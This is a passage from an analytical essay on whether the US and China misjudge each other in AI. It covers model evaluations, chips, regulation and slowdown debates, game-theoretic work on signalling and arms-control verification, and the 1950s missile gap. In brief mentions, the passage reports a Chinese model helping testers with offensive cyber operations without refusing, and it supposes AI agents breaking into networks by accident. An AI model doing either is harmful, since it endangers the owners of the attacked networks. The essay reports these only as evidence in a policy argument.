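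All of these estimates are in months, so the belief that published Chinese models are years behind is wrong. It is harder to say whether the gap is small. Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But people's preferences between answers are a poor guide to whether a model could break into a power company's computers.

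A politician could honestly cite CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as evidence of a tie or of a huge American lead, depending on the test they chose. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. CAISI also combines all its results into a single scale, on which 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so its odds were about 14 times better.

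On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, rather than eight. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so evaluators keep some questions secret. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and found that public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautioned that evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, which may lower the models' scores.

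CAISI is part of the US government, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the American lead growing, while Artificial Analysis found it roughly steady. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and the work on private tests gives some independent support to its larger estimate of the lead. Whether the lead was growing in the spring remains disputed.

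A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released only four months earlier. But in April, between the two releases, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the biggest jumps AISI had ever recorded. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the joint British and American test in July, which used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading American models took full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so a government with weak defences would still have reason to worry about it.

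By autumn, news readers in the two countries could have formed opposite impressions of whether China was catching up in AI. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months, and that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. New American models explain part of the difference. Artificial Analysis had also recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse.

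Many American officials believe that Chinese developers have kept up largely through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, which several Chinese companies deny. The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 is better at general tasks than at cyberattacks, since Anthropic's models refuse to answer advanced questions about attacking networks. This is suggestive, but GLM-5.2 showed the reverse pattern in CAISI's tests, trailing by less on cyber than it did overall. How much distillation has helped is disputed. If American officials overestimate it, they will expect Chinese progress to stall when companies block the practice, and may be surprised again.

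### Chips

In May, Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind" in AI while acknowledging that they had a very advanced industry. In November, he described China as "probably many years behind" in its effort to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The evidence on chips mostly supports him. Chinese AI chips made up more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025, according to the Fudan University researchers, but Washington restricts sales of the best American chips there. Enodo Economics reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun building immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. These are less advanced than the machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and they may not yet work at commercial scale. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because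 it could not get enough advanced chips. Still, "many years" is a guess, because nobody has measured the gap in chips as carefully as the gap in models.

America's long lead in chips has given it a lead of only months in AI models. An official who judges Chinese AI by China's chip factories will overestimate America's advantage.

### What Beijing wants from AI

Many American executives and politicians describe a race to build superintelligence, whose winner will dominate the world. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports a different view from an AI expert at a leading Chinese university, who spoke at a private meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. The expert described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to sell useful products. He acknowledged some Chinese interest in artificial general intelligence, but said it did not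 drive Communist Party policy or most investment. This is one unnamed person's account, relayed by an American advocate of cooperation, but it fits the Chinese government's public actions. Beijing has an "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy, and Xi Jinping focused a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 on open-source AI. Enodo Economics calls this a bet that many small improvements in factories, logistics and clinics will together matter more than a single breakthrough.

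The large Chinese developers also have ambitions beyond applications. In January 2026, senior figures from Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba met in Beijing at the AGI-Next conference to discuss how to build general intelligence, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. The South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reports that by June, Chinese developers were also trying to catch up in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These ambitions would be consistent with Daniel Remler's explanation that Beijing stresses applications because it lacks computing power.

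Some Chinese laboratories are pursuing superintelligence, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has organised its AI policy around a race to build it, although public evidence can't rule out a secret programme. Americans who treat the laboratories' ambitions as the government's are seeing a rival as more unified than it is, an error Jervis described.

Chinese analysts could make the same mistake about the United States. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", including ordinary commercial products. Someone in Beijing who took the phrase literally might conclude that Washington had committed to building superintelligence. Trump says AI will not take over the world and calls the idea a "hoax".

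### Whether China restrains its developers

Chinese companies have to follow rules too, but American opponents of regulation often argue that rules would hold back American companies while their Chinese competitors carried on. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States must not slow development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

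China regulates its AI developers, contrary to the belief that it leaves them unregulated. It has no comprehensive AI law, but it regulates recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and said in May that it was speeding up work on a general law, The Free Press Journal reports. MacCarthy writes that Chinese officials review models before release to control what they generate. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* adds that China has written AI oversight into its cybersecurity law, and that the minister of state security recently described misuse of AI as a danger to political security and ideological stability.

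It is less clear that these rules address the dangers that worry American safety researchers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did, and Kimi K3 helped testers with offensive cyber operations without refusing. In any case, people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

Chinese leaders do talk about losing control of AI. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that Premier Li Qiang warned of it in a June 2026 speech. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* describes an updated safety framework from the cyberspace regulator, which stresses the need to watch whether AI is outgrowing human control. These warnings do not limit how fast a company may train a stronger model, and Chinese executives have generally not asked for such a limit. A narrower American belief, that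 Beijing does little to slow the development of frontier models, therefore appears correct.

The same is largely true of Washington. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose to slow some of their work in 2026. The US government has more influence over release. According to MacCarthy, it uses export controls to decide which American models the public may use, which only approved users may use, and which nobody may use. Both governments can therefore keep a model off the market.

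### How each side reads the chip controls

One reason American officials give for restricting exports of advanced chips is that companies need them to train the strongest models, so fewer chips should slow China's progress in capabilities it could use against the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell such technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. Bessent argued in November that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, warned in May that they could narrow the gap to a few months through loopholes in the controls, rented computers abroad and distillation.

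People in China commonly see the controls as containment. The Fudan University researchers describe Washington as following a "binary logic" of preserving American dominance and stopping China from catching up. Much of this is correct. Bessent has called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, so Chinese analysts can conclude from public statements that Washington wants China to stay behind in AI.

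The broader belief that Washington wants to block Chinese development altogether is disputed. In May, the US Commerce Department reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia. A government trying to stop all Chinese progress would have refused these sales. But in November, Washington tightened the rules again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

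Chinese companies bought few H200s. Trump said in May that China had chosen not to buy them because it wanted to develop its own chips, but the Fudan University researchers blamed the American conditions. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering or a backdoor. The researchers thought Trump had mistaken an effect for a cause. Yet they also wrote that China was unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considered unreliable, which is close to what Trump had said. Both explanations are probably partly right.

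The dispute over chips has some features of the spiral model. Washington restricts chip sales to China because it fears what China might do with them, and China builds its own chips because it fears being cut off. Some Americans then take the Chinese chip programme as evidence of ambition. Supporters of the deterrence model would answer that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, and that selling it more American chips would only have helped it sooner.

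MacCarthy writes that American officials suspect Chinese users of planning to attack American infrastructure with American models, while Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use the same models against Chinese networks. The cyber tests show that the strongest models could help with such attacks, whatever either government intends. Chinese authorities have also told users to remove Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws would let Washington monitor them.

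### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, the state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that its real purpose was to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

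DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November. Senior Chinese specialists answered them at a forum in Hong Kong in December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

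They had grounds for suspicion. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead, tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. If both countries slowed down under those conditions, America would stay ahead. His concern about safety may still be sincere. Both executives said that their own companies had slowed internal work, and Altman said that this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. *Global Times* suspects that a slowdown would benefit the United States, while Trump, who also wants America to stay ahead, suspects that it would benefit China and thinks that critics of AI may be playing into China's hands.

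Chinese opinion is also more varied than the official replies. In February, China Daily published an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argued that safety should come first in any work on superintelligence (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

Even the speakers in Hong Kong were closer to Amodei than their opening remarks suggested. Gao was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting. In his latest essay, Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which the panellists agreed the industry was already dealing with. An American who read only that development was paramount would not have known that Gao accepted any limits. Chinese readers might not have learned from the *Global Times* editorial what Amodei wanted to limit.

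## How a dialogue channel is meant to correct false beliefs

A dialogue channel corrects a false belief only if six steps succeed: something happens, someone who knows about it decides to tell the other government, the message reaches that government, the right person receives it, that person believes it, and a decision changes as a result.

The sender can report only what it has noticed, so no hotline could have carried news of the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI noticed it. The sender must then choose to report it. A company may stay silent because it fears lawsuits, and a ministry may do so because it doesn't want to show a rival which of its networks are weak. If the sender does speak, the line may fail, a translator may make a mistake, or the message may go to the wrong place, as OpenAI's email to the Australian government did. A message that reaches the right official may still not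 convince her. Even if it does, she may be unable to recall forces that are already moving, or she may not be reassured enough to act differently.

Even if each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 53% of the time. Perfecting only the telephone line would raise that to 59%. Governments can buy better equipment fairly easily, but it does little to make the recipient believe the message, which is the step that most of the theory is about.

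### What a message does to a belief

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be restrained or hostile. A restrained rival will hold back from a race and always sends a reassuring message. A hostile rival will race regardless, but sends the same message with probability *m*, hoping to be believed. Among 200 such rivals, the 100 restrained ones all send the message, and so do 100*m* of the hostile ones. The chance that a message came from a restrained rival is therefore 100/(100 + 100*m*), or 1/(1 + *m*).

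| Chance that a hostile rival sends the message (*m*) | Belief that the rival is restrained, after the message |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the race described earlier, holding back is the better choice only if the chance of restraint is above two-thirds, so the message changes the decision only if *m* is below one half.

Cheap talk usually fails this test. If kind words carry no penalty and might lull the other side, a hostile government has good reason to say them, so *m* is close to 1 and the receiver's belief hardly changes. A costly signal lowers *m* because it is an action that would hurt a hostile government more than a restrained one. Reputation can also lower *m* if the receiver is likely to discover a lie and would ignore the sender's messages afterwards.

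A suspicious government is harder to reassure. If it initially sees only a one-in-five chance that the rival is restrained, *m* must be below one-eighth for the message to raise that estimate above two-thirds. An unreliable channel can also make a government more suspicious when no message arrives. If restrained rivals send the message 80% of the time and hostile ones send it 40% of the time, a government that starts with an estimate of 50% will raise it to 67% when it hears the message, but lower it to 25% when it hears nothing. A call that goes unanswered because nobody was on duty can therefore do more harm than having no line, which would have left the estimate at 50%.

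### Reasons to mislead

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments don't tell each other what they know. Imagine two states dividing $100, where a war would give the winner everything and cost each side $20. If both are sure of winning, each expects $80 from war and will accept nothing less, so they fight. If they shared their military secrets and agreed that the odds were even, each would expect only $30 from war, and both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that.

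But the same secrets are useful in bargaining. To win concessions, a state may exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. It may also hide its strength if disclosure would help the rival prepare, or hide its willingness to fight so as not to look like the aggressor. In AI, a government with a weak programme might hint that it has a strong one, while a government with an excellent hacking model might understate the model's abilities so that nobody repairs the flaws it can exploit.

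Fearon then considered a state deciding how much of a disputed territory to seize, after its opponent announces what it would fight for. If a tough announcement led the first state to take less, every opponent would make one, including those that would never fight. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war doesn't change.

Governments can make their words more credible by taking steps that are expensive, risky or damaging to go back on, such as building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad or making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Most of these steps show resolve, however, and some are credible because they are dangerous. Mobilising troops shows a rival that a state is serious partly by making war more likely.

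In a note, Fearon allowed that reputation can also make a government's statements credible if governments deal with each other often enough in similar situations. This is a reason to use a channel for many small, routine incidents before a serious one. But a government could still tell the truth for years and then lie in a major crisis.

Fearon argues that war can result from missing information or from states' inability to promise credibly that they will keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. A government could believe everything its rival said about its present plans and still fear what the rival would do once it had an overwhelming advantage.

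### When words are enough

In Fearon's model, the opponents all want their announcements to make the other side take less. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, some governments have a reason to speak frankly because they fear being the only one without weapons.

In the model, each government says either "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström found that these messages are informative even though every government wants the other side to stay unarmed. Governments for which arming is expensive say "Dove" and mean it. Those for which it is cheapest also say "Dove", but then arm. Governments in between care most about matching the other side's choice, and they say "Hawk" because it leads both sides to choose the same thing. If both say "Hawk", each knows the other is not among the most aggressive, so both hold back. If only one says it, both arm. If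 both say "Dove", the peaceful ones hold back and accept the risk that the other is lying.

In the earlier example, a hostile 5% led every government to arm. If governments can talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that about 62% are sincere doves, 27% are insincere doves and 11% are hawks, and that neither side arms in 39% of pairings. If only one government in a thousand would always arm, neither side arms in 82% of pairings, and the figure approaches 100% as such governments become rarer. Trusting the talk is still risky, because with the 5% minority, a sincere dove that hears "Dove" faces a 30% chance that its rival is about to arm.

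This result shows only that talk can help. In the same model, both governments can also ignore whatever the other says, and then nothing improves. Talk also doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström add that cheap talk cannot solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system. Similarly, a leader's sincere wish for peace would not stop a runaway AI agent.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, even minor misperceptions can prevent cooperation, and in many situations letting the countries talk first does not restore it. The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions about what governments are unsure of. It is hard to tell which assumptions fit Washington and Beijing.

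Words can also carry information because of the reactions they provoke. Trager (2010) pointed out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a state which comes to see another as hostile may arm, look for new allies or strike first. Even a threat that takes no effort to make can therefore harm the state that makes it, which gives the listener some reason to take it seriously. In Trager's simulations, such diplomacy made conflict less likely. But the model also shows that the second step in a channel can fail, because a determined state may keep quiet about its intentions to avoid provoking a response, even when speaking would have prevented a war.

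Conversation may also draw out information that a one-way notice, such as a form one duty officer sends to another, cannot. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a finding by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart that one side will reveal some information only after the other has revealed something of its own.

### Reassurance by deeds

When a government's words don't convince its rival, it can try to reassure the rival by taking a risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that this can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of cooperation. A trivial gesture doesn't reassure, because a hostile state would also make it and then wait for a better chance to cheat, but a peaceful state may not dare to make a very large one.

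A hostile government gives up almost nothing by publishing a safety guideline, while even a peaceful government would be exposed to attack if it disbanded its cyber forces. Telling the rival about a serious flaw in software that both countries use might be a middle option, because a government planning an attack would be giving up a flaw it could exploit.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and made each of them either benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but only the odds that their partner was benign, which were one-third, one-half or two-thirds. They played two rounds, and in each they chose whether to cooperate. These were the payoffs in the second round:

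| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Only the partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Only the player cooperates | $0 | $0 |

The first round used the second round's payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. When the odds of a benign partner are one-third, a calculating hostile player should imitate a benign one if the first-round stakes are below about two-thirds of the second-round stakes. If the first-round stakes are more than double the second-round stakes, a benign player should not risk cooperating. Between those limits, cooperation in the first round should identify a benign player with certainty.

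People behaved only roughly in this way. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence of a player's type. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round after middling stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts. But the theory also predicted that benign pairs would always end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and odds, and the actual rates were far lower.

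Low trust at the start also made reassurance much harder, although Kydd had argued that two peaceful states can find a suitable gesture however little they trust each other at first. The experiment suggests that people discount good evidence when they begin with a poor opinion of the other side, so reassurance may be especially hard between rivals with a long history of suspicion. However, the test was limited because the players were students competing for a dollar or so. They also could not send messages, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of talk.

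### Proof that gives too much away

Governments seldom allow inspection, even though it seems to let them check a rival's claims for themselves. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a "transparency–security trade-off". Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government could use what they learned to win a war or an arms race.

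Suppose inspections deter cheating only if they would catch it at least 70% of the time, but any inspection that would catch it more than 50% of the time would also show the inspectors how to attack the site. Then no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one. If a new procedure kept the site's other secrets hidden at detection rates up to 80%, both sides could accept a rate between 70% and 80%.

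A refusal can create a false belief. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices, largely because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors learned. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

The trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to make, spread over many sites or hard to distinguish from civilian goods, and for sites that hold other secrets. Between the world wars, governments could limit battleships without inspectors because spies could count them in the shipyards. They failed to limit military aircraft, partly because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for the same reasons.

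A large data centre is slow to build and easy to spot, but satellites cannot see what its computers are doing. To check that a company was not training a model to attack foreign networks, inspectors might have to examine its data, its code or the model itself, and an inspector with that much access could steal the model or look for its weaknesses. Incident reports raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because logs showing that an AI agent broke into a network by accident might also show others how to break in the same way.

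*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. As Katzke and Futerman summarise it, agreements are easiest when outsiders can tell the two uses apart and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition well, and Katzke and Futerman think attempts to control all of it are unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because they expect a project to build it to look different from most civilian AI work. States could also keep the computers used for training separate from those that run military systems. This may be too optimistic, because companies already train their strongest commercial models in very large data centres, and an inspector might have trouble telling one of these from a superintelligence project until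 late in its development.

Better instruments can ease the trade-off. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators proposed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. A similar sensor in a data centre might measure how much computation a training run used without revealing anything about the model. Governments could also give a neutral body access and let it report only whether the two sides were complying. Both governments would have to trust that body to be impartial and to keep out spies. Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

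### Why the record is hard to read

Comparing rivals that have dialogue channels with rivals that don't can make the channels look more or less effective than they are, because of a selection problem. Governments tend to set up hotlines after a frightening episode, and only if both sides are already willing to talk.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that rivals willing to talk have a 10% chance of a serious crisis in any decade, and rivals unwilling to talk have a 30% chance. If only the willing ones build hotlines, a study will find that crises are three times as common among rivals without hotlines, even if the hotlines do nothing. Now suppose that only rivals who have just had a scare build hotlines, which cut their risk from 40% to 30%, while rivals who never had a scare face a risk of 10%. The same comparison would make hotlines appear to triple the risk, even though they reduced it.

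Comparing the same two rivals before and after they open a channel does not isolate the channel's effect either. A scare that leads to a channel usually comes in an unusually bad period, so the next few years would probably have been calmer anyway. Other conditions may also have changed. According to New Books Network (2026), Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that domestic upheavals such as a change of leader can create opportunities for arms control. A new leader might sign an agreement and also pursue a milder foreign policy, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the agreement's effect.

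Counting crises can also miss successes, because if a phone call persuades a government that an intrusion was an accident, there may be no crisis to count. Researchers can learn more from individual episodes in which the archives show when a message arrived, who read it and what that person had been about to do.

### Objections to talking

Some critics worry, with some reason, that talks are a way of collecting intelligence. War on the Rocks describes President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let each superpower fly over the other's territory, as a potential intelligence windfall for Washington when Soviet security depended on hiding Soviet weakness. Governments can reply that they choose what to disclose. For example, a notice about an AI incident could give the time, the networks affected and the steps taken to stop it without describing the model's design. But leaving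 out details also makes the notice harder for the other side to check.

Talks may also reward stalling. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to keep the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's but had no intention of respecting the limit. A hostile government gains time this way only if the other side slows down during the talks. Washington and Beijing can discuss AI incidents without delaying any models, and if they want to agree to mutual limits, they can start with small ones.

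The charge that dialogue creates false comfort is harder to answer. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington becomes so attached to agreements that it overlooks violations to protect the process. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences, by contrast, says that past nuclear agreements reduced the risk of conflict and limited the areas of competition. Both could be right about different agreements. A channel that only reports incidents sets no limits to violate, but officials who have spent years building it may still be reluctant to call the other side's explanation a lie. One precaution is to have intelligence analysts judge the messages, rather than the diplomats who run the talks.

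## Two misjudged weapons programmes: the missile gap and Soviet biological weapons

Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union was deploying. Once satellite photographs became available, they largely corrected the estimates within about a year. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western governments saw only a small part of a Soviet biological weapons programme, while some Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had a secret programme of its own. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet programme mainly from an accident and from defectors, and later visits to the laboratories answered only some of their questions.

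### The estimates and the missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In December, American analysts wrote that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a set of internal review papers. In August 1958 they moved the date to 1961 or 1962. In a footnote to the 1958 document, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the analysts explained that they had chosen the numbers arbitrarily to illustrate what Soviet industry could do. They admitted they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

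From February 1960, analysts tried to forecast how many launchers the Soviet Union would probably have. The table gives their figures for mid-1961, except for the main estimate in the last row, which is for September 1961. The intelligence branches of the Air Force, Army and Navy could each record a dissent.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the main estimate |
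| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Agreed with the main estimate |

The Soviet Union actually had four ICBMs in mid-1961, according to the CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). The United States was already ahead. It had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, a few months before the Soviet Union did, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

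### Why the estimates were wrong

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted Americans to believe he had a large missile force. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. At the panel recorded in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Russian records show a leader who feared an American attack and bluffed because he was weak. Khrushchev may also have been able to check whether the bluff was working. John Prados, another historian on the panel, said that William Whalen, a US Army officer who was spying for Moscow, had access to the American estimates.

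American analysts had little evidence to set against these claims. The CIA had no well-placed spy in the Soviet missile programme for most of the 1950s, and its U-2 aircraft had photographed only part of the country. Analysts could follow missile tests, but they drew the wrong conclusions from them about deployment. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but there had been only 25. The panel concluded that this was not a crash programme, but still expected the Soviet Union to deploy the missile, known in the West as the SS-6, because testing continued. Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few. The SS-6 was reliable and became the main rocket of the Soviet space programme, but it was enormous and could not hold its fuel for long, so they preferred to wait for a smaller missile.

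Some evidence suggested that the estimates were wrong. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and by April 1960 nobody had identified a single operational ICBM outside the test range. But the analysts reasoned that they could not treat a lack of evidence as proof that the missiles did not exist. The weight it deserved depended on how much of the country they had seen. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the Soviet Union had ten launch complexes at random locations, photographs covering 10% of the likely territory would have a 35% chance of missing all ten, while photographs covering half of it would have about a 0.1% chance.

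Analysts also interpreted the evidence based on what they thought Moscow wanted. In the mid-1950s they had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers by 1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan told the Kennedy Library audience that when CIA economists showed Soviet factories were building far fewer, officials decided Moscow must be building 500 missiles instead. Most of them assumed that the Soviet Union was trying to acquire the ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a surprise attack. A dozen missiles could not do that, so accepting such a low number would have meant reconsidering Soviet intentions too. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate.

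The armed services and politicians had their own interests in the debate over the missile gap. A high estimate of Soviet missiles strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy stood to gain less from one. Democrats used the gap to attack President Eisenhower before the 1960 election. Until the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, Eisenhower could not explain why he doubted the gap without revealing the secret U-2 flights. In October 1960, John F. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Historians have sometimes excused Kennedy by saying that nobody told him the truth, but Day rejects that claim in *Of myths and missiles*.

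Self-interest explains the disagreements between agencies better than it explains the error they shared. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its forecast of August 1960 was more than thirty times too high, and even the Army and Navy's was about twelve times too high. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the Air Force had made its estimates in good faith. Sherman Kent, who supervised the national estimates, wrote in a draft note in February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so poor that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers because the threat was too important to leave out, and those numbers then looked more certain than they were.

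### How satellites corrected the count

The U-2 that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960 was on its way to photograph suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter believe that its pictures would have identified both and shown that a newer missile was coming. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped after the shootdown. In August, the first successful mission of the Corona satellite programme returned more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The satellite's pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but launch sites were large enough to be visible in them.

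Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In October 1960, a new missile exploded at the test range and killed Marshal Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. The Soviet government said he had died in an air crash. American analysts gradually worked out what had happened and realised that the Soviet Union might be skipping the SS-6. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. Parkinson and Potter think his word alone would not have settled the matter.

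Satellite photographs from that summer did. They showed that launch sites in the field closely resembled installations at the test range, so analysts now knew what to look for. By September the analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many suspected sites had turned out to contain none. In the estimate that followed, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), they put the force at 10 to 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963. Air Force intelligence still disagreed and predicted about 250. The actual number in 1963 was 91. Kaplan recalled that for years afterwards some Air Force officers showed photographs of isolated towers and large buildings in Siberia and suggested that each might hide a missile.

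### What the United States built

The Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. It did not cut its plans in 1961 to match the new, lower count of Soviet missiles. By September 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 submarine missile launchers and about 600 long-range bombers, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). He said that planners had to assume the "worst plausible case".

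Naftali says Kennedy asked McNamara why the United States needed so many missiles when the Soviet Union had fewer than expected. The answer, in effect, was that cutting the number was politically too risky, because Moscow might begin a large programme the next day and be ahead in four years. Satellite counts of existing launchers could not show what Soviet leaders would decide to build later.

The Soviet Union did build more ICBM launchers, and had an estimated 1,527 by October 1972, according to a government paper published by The Black Vault, a private archive. During the 1960s, American analysts made the opposite error and underestimated the build-up. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that the analysts did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the American force. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States had underestimated Soviet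 deployments for much longer than the roughly three years in which it expected a missile gap.

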